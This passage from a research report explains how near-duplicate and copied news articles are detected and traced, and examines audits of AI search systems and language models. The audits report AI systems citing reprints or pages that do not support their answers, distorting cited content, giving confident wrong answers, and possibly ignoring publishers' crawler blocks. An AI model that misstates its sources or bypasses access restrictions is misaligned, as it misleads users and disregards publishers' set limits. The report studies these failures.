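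Another method, SimHash, compresses a whole page into a short fingerprint. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) describes a version developed for Google's crawler. The software splits a page into weighted features, such as words and phrases, and hashes each feature into 64 bits. For each of the 64 positions, it adds the feature's weight if the bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0. Positions with a positive total become 1 in the fingerprint, and the others become 0. A small change to the page shifts the totals only slightly, so the fingerprints of near-duplicates differ in only a few bits. For a collection of eight billion pages, Manku and colleagues found a limit of three differing bits reasonable.

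To save bandwidth and storage, the crawler was supposed to ignore a newly crawled page, and the links on it, if the page was a near-duplicate of one already in the collection. This design favours the page the crawler reached first, which may not be the one published first. If the crawler visited the Gazette every few minutes and the agency once an hour, the Gazette's reprint would enter the collection before the original. Google's current system may work differently.

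### How well the detector performs

Of the 150 linked pairs that Metales and colleagues checked, 123 were genuine copies, a precision of 82 percent. All 27 false matches came from boilerplate, meaning text that recurs on many pages, such as login prompts, paywall notices and templates for routine reports. When the researchers deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles, the detector still linked 119 of the pairs, and 116 of them were genuine. Precision rose to 97 percent, but the detector missed seven genuine copies it had previously caught. The share of linked articles in the full sample stayed at 18.9 percent, so boilerplate does not explain the headline figure.

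This kind of cleaning can also remove evidence of where an article came from. A standard line crediting a news agency often appears in more than 20 articles, so the filter would delete it along with the login prompts. A system that tracks provenance should extract the credits before it cleans the text.

The researchers tested the detector on copies they made of 200 articles. To imitate the way newspapers edit agency stories, they removed the dateline, the agency credit, the first line and the last 30 percent of each article. The detector linked 92 percent of these edited copies to their originals. It may be less reliable on real reprints, since an editor can also add a local opening or move paragraphs. The detector compared only the first 2,000 characters of each article. When the researchers also compared the last 2,000, which can reveal agency copy placed below a local opening, the share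 of linked articles rose to 20.0 percent, although some of the extra links came from shared closing text.

The detector linked none of the rewrites by Microsoft's phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to their originals. The researchers had asked phi4 to retell each of the 200 articles as a different newspaper would, while keeping every fact, name and number. The median Jaccard similarity was between 0.04 and 0.06. For example, "The company will cut 4,000 jobs when it shuts the plant" and "Closing the factory will cost 4,000 people their work" report the same thing but have no five-word run in common.

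### Recognising a rewrite

Software can look for similar meanings instead of identical words. Many systems do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a project on checking claims, added an embedding comparison after MinHash because MinHash missed paraphrased claims.

This is harder for news because reporters who cover the same event separately also write articles with similar meanings. In tests by Metales and colleagues, rewrites had median similarity scores of 0.89 to 0.98, depending on the embedding model, while confirmed independent reports had median scores of 0.84 to 0.94. A threshold low enough to catch most rewrites would also merge many independent reports.

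An easier version of the task gives better results. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) took sentences from 10,000 educational web pages, had a language model paraphrase them, and searched for the page each one came from. Its method, which allows for substituted, added and missing words, ranked the correct page first 86 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a tool that matches exact phrases. The task was easier because every sentence had a source in the collection and random educational pages rarely describe the same event. A search for news of the plant closure would return many plausible sources, and an independent report would have no source among them.

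Metales and colleagues propose a test based on new information. Someone who rewrites an article tends to keep its names, numbers and dates, while a reporter who investigates separately usually finds other witnesses and figures. Their entity-novelty test extracts these items, together with quoted passages, from an earlier report o and a later report r. The novelty of the later report is:

N(r | o) = items in r that do not appear in o / all items in r

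The test marks the later report as a copy if its novelty score is below 0.4. Suppose a blogger's version of the plant story contains ten items, and nine of them are also in the agency's report. Its novelty is 0.1, so it is marked as a copy. If a rival reporter attends a union meeting and writes an article with ten items, six of them new, the novelty is 0.6 and the article counts as independent.

The researchers compared the three language models' rewrites with 100 pairs of articles that two of the authors had labelled as independent reports of the same event. The test separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen rewrite looks more like a copy than a randomly chosen independent report, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At a threshold of 0.4, the test caught between 81 and 91 percent of the rewrites, depending on the model,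 and wrongly marked one of the 100 independent reports as a copy. When the researchers also told phi4 to invent a few plausible details, the test caught 74 percent of its rewrites.

The test did much worse on articles that people had written from a shared source, such as an agency story or a press release, recognising only 11 of 63 (17 percent). Journalists who rewrite a press release usually add names and figures, which makes the article look independent. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30 percent of these articles but wrongly mark five of the 100 independent ones. The ordinary detector would not help here, because the researchers chose pairs with a Jaccard similarity below 0.2.

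The high AUC therefore applies to artificial copies, written by language models that had been told to keep every name and number, which is exactly what the test checks for. A simple comparison of word frequencies did about as well on the same rewrites. The test also doesn't measure what an article says about its items, so "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" get the same score. In ordinary journalism, such software will still count many articles from one source as independent reports.

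### Why a copy chain is not a lineage

Jaccard similarity is symmetric, so comparing the agency's page with the Gazette's gives the same score in both directions. A detector can use that score to group the two pages, but not to determine which copied the other. Containment is not symmetric, but it also leaves the direction of copying ambiguous. If all of a short article appears within a long one, the short one may be an abridgement or the long one may be an expansion.

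The original may not be in the group. If an agency sends a story only to subscribers, a crawler finds only the reprints, and the earliest one looks like the source of the rest. Metales and colleagues give the example of two articles that each summarise the same press release and a third that copies one of them. Software can put all three in one chain, even though neither of the first two copied the other.

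Chains can also connect texts that have little in common. Broder pointed out that successive versions of a paper may be roughly the same even though version 100 is very different from version 1. This was a small problem in CC-News. Of the chains with three or more articles, 5 percent contained a pair with a similarity below 0.6, and 98 percent of the articles in those chains closely matched the earliest one.

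The boundaries of a chain also depend on the software. *From Zero to Hero* compares two tools on the same sample of 100,000 documents. The tools agreed on 99.2 percent of decisions about individual documents, but the second reproduced only 71.9 percent of the first one's clusters exactly. This difference has little effect on a count of copies, but it can distort a count of independent reports, because splitting one chain in two adds an extra report.

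### Evidence of direction

Publication times are the most obvious clue to who copied whom. *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018) looked for nearly identical articles at 92 news sources, found some at 67 of them, and drew an arrow from each later article to the earlier one. The paper notes that this creates redundant links. If several outlets copy an Associated Press story, each copy is linked to the agency's story and also to every copy published before it. In the car plant example, eleven pages with different publication times would produce 55 arrows, of which only ten would be correct if every outlet copied directly from the agency.

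Choosing the earliest page in each chain avoids most of these false links. In CC-News, the earliest article was most often on the site of an agency, such as Reuters, or of a subscriber that carried agency material. But dates can mislead. If the agency's page shows the time of its noon correction, it will appear newer than the Gazette's morning reprint.

Credits provide more direct evidence, because a line such as "Reuters" at the top of a reprint names the source, but many copies have no such line. Metales and colleagues used software to find 167 pairs of articles that seemed to be about the same event, and only 5 percent of the pairs shared an agency or press-release credit. They read 40 of these pairs and found that seven, or 18 percent, had a common source. The sample is small, but it suggests that shared credits reveal only a minority of the shared sources among articles with different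 wording. Records of media ownership could help identify articles exchanged between newspapers owned by the same company.

A link in the text can show a relationship that the credits leave out. If the blogger links to the Gazette, and the Gazette credits the agency, the link and the credit together give the full lineage. But a link proves only that the author knew of the page. The blogger might have copied the story from a radio station and linked to the Gazette for background.

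### Canonical tags and blocked copies

A reprint can use a canonical tag to give the original's address, but Google now advises against relying on the tag for syndicated articles. Google changed its guidance in May 2023. According to Search Engine Land, it had previously advised publishers to require syndication partners to add the tag.

Google admits in *Avoid article duplication in Google News* that its systems can have trouble identifying the original when an article has many versions. Partners can use a "noindex" tag to keep a reprint out of Google News alone or out of Google Search as well. If the Gazette blocked only Google News, its reprint could still appear in Google Search and so remain available to the AI features that use the search index.

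Google's search liaison defended the change in a January 2024 post that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced. He wrote that it is hard to treat pages on different sites as versions of one page, and that blocking the reprint removes any confusion because it can no longer rank. GSQi, a search consultancy, reached a similar conclusion from a case study in which Google often ranked a partner's copy above the original even when the partner had set the canonical tag correctly.

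Blocking may suit publishers who want their own pages to rank, but it doesn't record where a text came from. A canonical tag links a copy to its original, while a noindex tag only keeps the copy out of search results. The tags in Google's instructions also name Google's crawlers specifically, so another company's AI search system could still index the reprint, and the tag wouldn't identify the agency as the source. If an agency followed Google's advice and ignored Bing's, other companies would find its reprints harder to trace.

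Canonical tags do not prove origin either. Anyone who controls a page can point its tag anywhere, and Google warns that attackers sometimes hack sites and add tags that point to spam. Even an accurate tag contains only an address, not the time of copying, the licence terms or the version the partner received. An identifier and a version number that stayed with each agency story would be more useful. The same identifier on eleven pages would show a search engine that they carried one report, and the version numbers would show which six were out of date.

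### Copying revealed by shared mistakes

When credits and tags are missing, shared errors can reveal a connection between sources. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes a method for databases in which many sources answer the same questions, such as who wrote a book. Each question has one true answer and many possible false ones, so two careful, independent sources will often agree on the true answer but are unlikely to give the same false one.

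The method compares how probable an agreement is with and without copying. Let ε be the probability that a source working alone gets an answer wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the probability that a copier copies any given answer. Two independent sources give the same false answer with probability ε² / n. If one copies from the other, the probability is:

c × ε + (1 − c) × ε² / n

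In one of their experiments, Dong and colleagues set ε to 0.2, n to 100 and c to 0.8. With those values, a single question changes the odds of copying as follows:

| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | × 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | × 400 |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | ÷ 5 |

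The calculation starts from an assumed 20 percent chance that any two sources are connected by copying. One shared true answer raises this to 23 percent, while one shared false answer raises it to 99 percent. It would take 33 shared true answers to provide as much evidence of copying as one shared false answer.

The misprint studies rely on the same inference, with the same caveat. The formula treats all false answers as equally likely, but some mistakes are easy to make twice, like the page number 681 that Specht found across unrelated fields. Adding a zero to 400 is also an easy mistake, so two outlets that both print 4,000 could have made it independently. Coincidence would be much less likely if both had printed 4,137.

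Shared false answers are stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones, as *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) shows with an example about US state capitals. When two unreliable sources share four answers, three of them false, the method calculates a probability of copying above 99.99 percent. When two highly accurate sources share four true answers, the probability is 21 percent, barely above the 20 percent assumed at the start.

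The method needs to know which answers are false to detect copying, but it also needs to know who copied to tell which answers are false, since copied errors can outnumber correct answers. Dong and colleagues deal with this by repeating the calculation. In their main example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources have copied from a third that makes several mistakes. A simple majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers. The first round finds probable copying among these three sources and also between the other two, which agree on three answers. The method then gives less weight to the suspected copies and recalculates the answers. In the second round, the answers that the other two sources share turn out to be true, so the probability of copying between them falls from 87 to 18 percent. Once the method also accounts for each source's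 accuracy, it gets all five employers right.

The method still gives suspected copies some weight, because a copier may have checked some answers or added its own. Suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40 percent chance of being connected, and a copier has an 80 percent chance of having copied any given answer. The method counts them as about 2.1 sources instead of three. An AI search system could use a similar calculation to estimate how many independent reports support a claim.

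The researchers also tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, using the author lists on the covers of 100 books as the standard. Majority voting got 71 of the 100 right. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and also considering accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89. The method identified 508 pairs of stores as probably connected. Comparing the results with the covers shows that the method improved the answers, but not whether the stores in those pairs copied from each other.

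Accuracy can also help show which source copied the other. If a store is careless in general but very accurate on the books it shares with another store, it probably copied those entries. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) uses the same idea to identify partial copiers. The clue is often weak. In the five-source example, the method correctly found the group of three but gave nearly even odds on who had copied from whom.

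The method has other limits when applied to news. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that it becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share. If the agency had printed 400 from the start, ten accurate reprints would look much like ten independent reports. A single article also contains few checkable facts. Pooling thousands of articles could show that the Gazette often copies from the agency, but not whether it copied a particular story.

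Changes over time can supply some of the missing evidence. The survey describes a method that infers copying from the order in which sources update their answers. In the car plant example, stored versions of the pages would show the agency changing 4,000 to 400 at noon and four other outlets making the same change afterwards, which would suggest that the four follow the agency. The Gazette never made the change, so its update history does not connect it to the agency, although the text the two pages share still does. Unless the agency's page mentions the correction, a system needs a version of that page saved before noon to detect that the agency once printed 4,000 too.

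## How often do AI search systems cite a copy or the wrong page?

AI search systems often cite pages that do not support their answers. Recent audits put the rate between one claim in nine and nearly one citation in three, depending on the product and on what the researchers counted. How often the systems cite a copy instead of the original is much less certain, because few audits trace where a cited page's text came from. The most direct count found that 6 percent of citations to news publications led to syndicated articles, but its method misses many kinds of copy.

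### The first broad test

In February 2025, the Tow Center tested eight AI search tools on excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each tool had to give the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results, so a competent search would have found the right page.

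The tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37 percent for Perplexity and 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles than the free ones but made more errors, because they were less likely to decline to answer.

These error rates combine several faults, including links to reprints, unrelated articles and made-up addresses. The Tow Center gave examples of tools citing copies but no overall rate. Its most specific figure is for Perplexity Pro, which cited syndicated copies in three of ten queries about the Texas Tribune, a Perplexity partner. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is 7 to 65 percent.

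The test is also a poor guide to current products. Companies have since replaced the models it covered, and most people ask about a subject rather than the origin of a pasted paragraph. The researchers ran each query only once, although the cited pages can change from one run to the next. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that the sources shown differed between systems and between repeated requests.

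### Correct answers without the original

Newer systems are much better at finding facts in the news, but they seldom cite the outlet whose article a test question came from. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, which a language model had written from same-day BBC News articles in six languages. The researchers told the chatbots to cite any sources they consulted.

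| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers that cited the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 0% |

The two Gemini models answered 94 and 96 percent of the questions correctly, but some of their links went through a Google redirect that the researchers could not trace automatically. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered nine in ten questions correctly and never cited the BBC. At least about two thirds of Grok 4's answers were correct and had no BBC link. This minimum assumes that every Grok 4 answer citing the BBC was correct.

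A correct answer can cite another outlet's page because several outlets usually report the same fact. The other outlet's reporter may have attended the same press conference as the BBC's, an agency may have supplied both outlets, or a website may have rewritten the BBC's article. The other outlet is a legitimate source in the first case, but presenting the website as the source in the last case is a provenance error. Suzgun and colleagues describe the cited pages as "secondary or derivative sources", but they did not check which ones had copied the BBC.

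Some of the correct answers may not have come from the cited pages. With web search switched off, the chatbots still correctly answered 51 to 61 percent of the questions about the United States and Canada, either from their training data or by guessing among five options. Frequent citation was not a sign of accuracy. GPT-5 included a link in 98 percent of its answers, more than all but one other chatbot, but ranked fifth in accuracy.

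When the chatbots were wrong, they had often relied on a page about the same subject that gave different details. Suzgun and colleagues call this source divergence, and it accounted for 490 of the 1,497 errors (32.7 percent). Failure to find any useful page accounted for 38.8 percent. In one example of source divergence, a BBC Hindi article stated that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant mariners, but the chatbot used the figure of 10 to 12 percent from English-language sources. The error categories are approximate because three language models assigned them, and all three agreed in only 54.5 percent of cases.

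Source divergence is mainly a retrieval failure, and it can occur without a provenance error. Suppose a test question about the car plant is based on the agency's corrected page, which gives 400 job losses. One system finds a trade magazine that also counts supplier jobs, answers "600, including suppliers" and links to the magazine. The test marks this answer wrong, although the magazine's page supports the figure and the link correctly shows where the system found it. Another system answers "400" and links to an updated reprint. It gets full marks, although the link credits an outlet that did none of the reporting.

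Users can also introduce a provenance error by misremembering who reported something. Suzgun and colleagues included this kind of error in a set of questions with false premises. One question attributed a figure to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, when a BBC article had credited the Center for Progressive Reform. Across all the false premises, which also included wrong dates and invented details, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 20 percent and GPT-5 accepted 64 percent. The researchers did not report a separate rate for false attributions.

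Intermediaries also displaced local reporting in answers to Hindi questions. English Wikipedia, whose articles on current events summarise other people's reporting, received 3.1 percent of the citations for these questions, more than any Hindi news outlet. The chatbots answered 79 percent of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other languages. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages.

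### Pages that do not support the answer

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked by hand 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of the answers. This category covers claims that the cited page does not support, answers without sources, and false or uncheckable statements about sources. The rate was 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT, and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity.

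One Gemini answer combined several of these problems. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed part of its account to a satirical Radio France programme but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. It also mentioned a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page credited the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled *Le Monde* article, so most readers who followed these references could not have found where the claim began.

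The EBU's figures may not reflect ordinary use. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the broadcasters were judging answers that could affect their reputations. The BBC's own ratings did show signs of improvement, with the share of answers that had a significant problem of any kind falling from 51 percent in its previous study to 37 percent.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a much larger dataset called CiteTrace. They asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. They downloaded the cited pages where they could, then used a language model to check 761,495 citations against them. The answer distorted the page in 30.6 percent of cases. Few of these distortions were subtle, since most citations were either fully supported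 by the page or had no basis in it.

CiteTrace also rates whether a type of source suits the subject, and 27.1 percent of citations failed, for example because the answer cited a personal blog on a medical question. The score depends only on the subject and the type of publication, not on originality, so the agency's page and the Gazette's reprint should score the same if both count as news. A blog that published a finding first could score lower than an official website that copied it. The type of publication also doesn't show who or what wrote the page. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention an audit in which about 16 percent of cited sources were AI-generated.

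Models that did well on one of CiteTrace's measures often did badly on the other. Only 8.0 percent of GPT-5's citations went to unsuitable types of source, but 42.3 percent distorted the content of the cited page. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1 and 12.3 percent. Readers may not be able to detect such differences from the answer alone. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while those from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs.

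*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found the lowest error rate, with nearly one claim in nine lacking support. Petrova reported the result on 2 November 2026 in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical AI Overviews, points out that the study used non-medical searches, so the rate may not apply to health questions.

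These audits cannot be used together to rank the products, because the EBU counted answers, Seo and colleagues counted citations and the Google study counted claims. The same system can have a different error rate depending on which unit is counted. For example, if 11 percent of claims lack support and errors occur independently, an answer with three claims has a 1 − 0.89³ ≈ 30 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

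Results also depend on which links the researchers record. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* found that AI Overviews cited an average of 5.8 pages in the text and 7.2 in the source panel. Researchers who recorded only the links in the text would miss a reprint that appeared only in the panel.

### Counting syndicated copies

None of these rates separates originals from reprints. BuzzStream's *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations* comes closer by counting citations to syndicated articles. BuzzStream, which sells public relations software, analysed 4 million citations from ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode over one week beginning 27 January 2026. News publications received 14 percent of the citations, and 6.2 percent of those went to syndicated articles, or 0.9 percent of all citations.

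The true share of copies is probably higher. BuzzStream looked for articles on well-known syndication networks, such as MSN and Yahoo, and for authors whose names did not match the publication. This method could miss the Gazette's reprint if the newspaper had removed the agency's byline, and it would almost certainly miss a rewrite under a local reporter's name. The questions were also about major brands, such as whether Sony is better than Bose, and local news sites received only 0.18 percent of the news citations. Questions about local events might produce more citations of newspapers that depend on agency copy.

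In the CC-News collection, by comparison, about 12.7 percent of articles were extra copies of a story from another outlet. The CC-News detector compared the texts themselves, so it found agency stories and exchanges between newspapers with the same owner that BuzzStream's method could easily miss. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show that AI search systems avoid copies. Running a similar detector on the pages they cite would give a fairer comparison.

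AI search products can differ in which version of an article they cite. When the consultancy GSQi looked up one syndicated article in several products, a partner's copy came first in Google's AI Overview and ordinary search results, while Google News showed the original. ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the copy, and ChatGPT did not cite the original at all. For another article, Gemini gave no sources until GSQi reworded the prompt as a question, and then it cited the original. GSQi chose these examples, so they cannot be used to estimate how often these products cite a copy.

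Copies can also let a system answer from paywalled journalism. For *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) took 140 Canadian news articles and asked four models with web search about them. The answers covered some of the article's distinctive reporting in 64 percent of cases for paywalled outlets and 70 percent for free ones. Bridgman and Owen attribute the small difference mainly to free versions elsewhere, including agency stories and reposts. In some logs, however, models cited the paywalled pages directly.

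When the researchers asked a general question about an article's subject, 52 percent of answers linked to a Canadian news site, though not necessarily the one that had published the article. Depending on the model, only 1 to 16 percent of answers named the original outlet in the text. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, between 74 and 97 percent did. The models can therefore name a source on request, but this result doesn't show that they can identify the original, because the question had already supplied the name.

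### Reviews and primary studies

Readers of research literature often reach an original study through a review article. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could find the original experiments. In July 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 20 medical questions, requesting primary studies and telling the chatbots not to use reviews. The questions came from new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, so they could compare each answer with the studies Cochrane's experts had selected.

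The average answer listed 39 percent of the studies in the corresponding Cochrane review. ChatGPT found 63 percent, Claude 37 percent and Gemini 17 percent. The chatbots were more likely to list larger trials, with 50 percent higher odds for each doubling of the number of participants. A reader who relied on the listed studies would have seen a selective part of the evidence, as in Greenberg's citation network.

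Claude mentioned a Cochrane review in 66 of its 240 answers, despite the instruction. In 17 of those, it said it had used a review to find or check primary studies. ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned no Cochrane reviews, but they may still have used them, as the researchers saw only the final answers. If a chatbot took its list of experiments from a review and cited only the experiments, the researchers could not have detected the triangular citations.

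The results do not show whether the chatbots searched well or copied references from an earlier review. The average answer included 39 percent of the studies that Cochrane had accepted but only 5 percent of those it had considered and rejected, and either method would favour the accepted studies. The prompt also ruled out reviews, so the experiment does not show how often chatbots cite them in place of primary studies when users give no such instruction.

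### Why systems choose copies and secondary sources

Blocked crawlers are the simplest explanation for citing a copy. According to Search Engine Journal, BuzzStream found that 71 percent of top news publishers block bots that retrieve pages for AI answers. A system that obeys the block can then reach only the reprints, as with USA Today. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action over unauthorised use of its content, which is consistent with the near-total absence of BBC links in answers from GPT-5 and Claude. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok 4 cited the BBC more often because its crawler was less likely to obey such restrictions, not because its search was better.

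Blocked crawlers do not explain every failure. No publisher in the Tow Center test blocked Copilot, yet it declined more questions than it answered. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer.

Blocking a crawler also does not reliably keep a publisher's text out of AI answers. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked its crawler. It may have ignored the blocks or found the text on other sites. The publishers' server logs could help show which, if the crawler identified itself. A stronger test of blocking would record a system's citations before and after a publisher changed its robots.txt file, while the publisher's licensed reprints stayed online.

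Licensing deals can give a system direct access to the original, but they have not guaranteed correct links. *Time* had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers that the tools in the Tow Center test identified most accurately. Hearst also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from Hearst's *San Francisco Chronicle* and gave no link for that one. Ten excerpts per publisher are too few to measure the effect of a deal unless the effect is very large.

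Not having a licensing deal may have a clearer effect. Suzgun and colleagues cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which found no BBC content in ChatGPT's answers about UK news and linked its absence to licensing. In the EBU study, Radio-Canada calculated that 58 percent of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were from Wikipedia. Radio-Canada's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which the EBU suggests may explain the reliance on Wikipedia. A publisher without a deal may also block crawlers, so neither case isolates the effect of licensing.

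If a system can reach both the original and the copy, its choice depends on how it searches and ranks pages. CiteTrace provides the best evidence that this differs between companies. Company-level differences accounted for 96 percent of the variation in source suitability and 88 percent of the variation in how faithfully answers reflected their sources. CiteTrace has only two models per company, but both figures are far above the roughly 44 percent of variation among the ten model averages that random pairs would be expected to account for.

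Models from one company usually share a search backend, the index and ranking software that supplies their pages. Perplexity's reasoning model distorted 18 percent of its citations, compared with 34 percent for its standard model, but their rates of unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points. Better reasoning seems to improve how a model uses the pages it receives but to have little effect on which pages it gets. Models from the same company also share training methods and perhaps hidden instructions about sources, so the search backend may not cause all of the difference between companies.

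One company's products can also select different sources. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes an audit by Grossman and colleagues that found little overlap among the sources shown by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. Zhen and colleagues found that the app and web versions of the same Chinese assistant shared only about half of their cited sites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* concludes that AI Overviews select sources independently of Google's ranking algorithm, whereas Google says its AI features rely on its core ranking systems. Both claims could be true because of query fan-out, since a page may rank highly for one of the queries the system generates but not for the user's own.

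A system may read the original and still not cite it. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined the search logs of about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's models visited a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited a median of five. If the system read the agency's page but did not cite it, a blocked crawler or a missing licence cannot explain a link to the Gazette. OpenAI's logs listed almost exactly the pages that its models cited, probably because the company had left out the rest. An auditor cannot tell from such logs whether the system failed to reach the original or read it and cited a copy.

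## Do language models count copies as independent confirmation?

A search for the car plant story can return the Gazette's page and five other reprints that still give 4,000. Because all six copy one report, together they are hardly stronger evidence than that report alone. In experiments, language models often fail to distinguish copies from independent reports, and some are far more likely to accept a claim after three copies than after one report. The size of the effect depends on the model and the task, and most of the models tested were small or are now old.

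### What a copy adds

Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true before anyone reports it, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an outlet has a 60 percent chance of publishing the claim if it is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. A report is then three times as likely if the claim is true, so by Bayes' theorem it triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. A second independent report raises the probability to 50 percent and a third to 75 percent.

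Two exact copies of the first report leave the probability that the claim is true at 25 percent. An outlet that reprints whatever the agency sends will publish the claim whether it is true or false, so its page doesn't change the odds.

Multiplying the odds for each report is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent. That is, if we already know whether the claim is true, learning that one outlet published it doesn't change the probability that another did. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same condition for adding the votes of several AI agents.

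Many real cases fall between copying and independence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites the philosopher Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same agency report would give him somewhat better evidence, but not as good as two that had each sent a reporter.

The calculation can be extended to such cases. Suppose that each later outlet has a 50 percent chance of copying the first report and otherwise does its own reporting. If the claim is true, a later outlet will publish it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and if it is false, with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Each later report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33 instead of 3:

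| Evidence | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| No report | 10% |
| One report | 25% |
| One report and two exact copies | 25% |
| One report and two that may be copies | 37% |
| Three independent reports | 75% |

A reprint can also provide some independent evidence if the editor checked the story first and would have dropped it had the check failed. The Gazette's editor did no such check, so the paper's reprint adds no evidence to the agency's report.

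### Three reprints instead of one report

Metales and colleagues tested whether language models respond to copies in this way. They asked four models to act as fact-checkers and judge claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". Each claim came with one or more single-sentence reports from invented outlets, and the model had to answer True or False. Because the people did not exist, the models could not draw on parametric memory. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

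| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

Without a report, no model accepted more than 1 percent of the claims. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points.

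The first two columns would match if the models had given copies no extra weight. For phi4, 55 of the 80 answers changed from False to True when two copies were added to the original report, and none changed the other way. For Llama 3.2, 52 answers changed to True and none to False. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 changed to True and 12 to False, which is too close to chance to establish an effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered True nearly every time after one report, so copies could change few of its answers to True.

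The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at almost the same rates. Copies therefore made the models more likely to accept a claim, but no better at telling whether it was true.

The jump from 21 to 90 percent could reflect a much smaller rise in phi4's estimate of the probability. If a model rates 80 similar claims just below even odds, a slight increase in its estimates can change most of its answers from False to True. In a second round, the researchers also allowed the answer Unsure. After one report, phi4 accepted a third of the false claims and answered Unsure for the rest. After three copies, it accepted 96 percent. Acceptance rates still don't measure how far a model's estimate is from the correct probability. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) offers a stricter standard by calculating the exact probability for reports that share a noisy source,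 at four levels of dependence.

The outlets' names also mattered. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent. Syndication puts the same text under several names, which is more persuasive. But attributing the identical reports to famous outlets (Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News) lowered acceptance to 55 percent for phi4 and 50 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rivals may itself look suspicious.

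Adding copies did not always increase acceptance of false claims. Llama 3.2 and phi4 both accepted fewer after ten copies than after three. Phi4 still accepted 93 percent when the three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports, so a longer prompt does not explain its drop.

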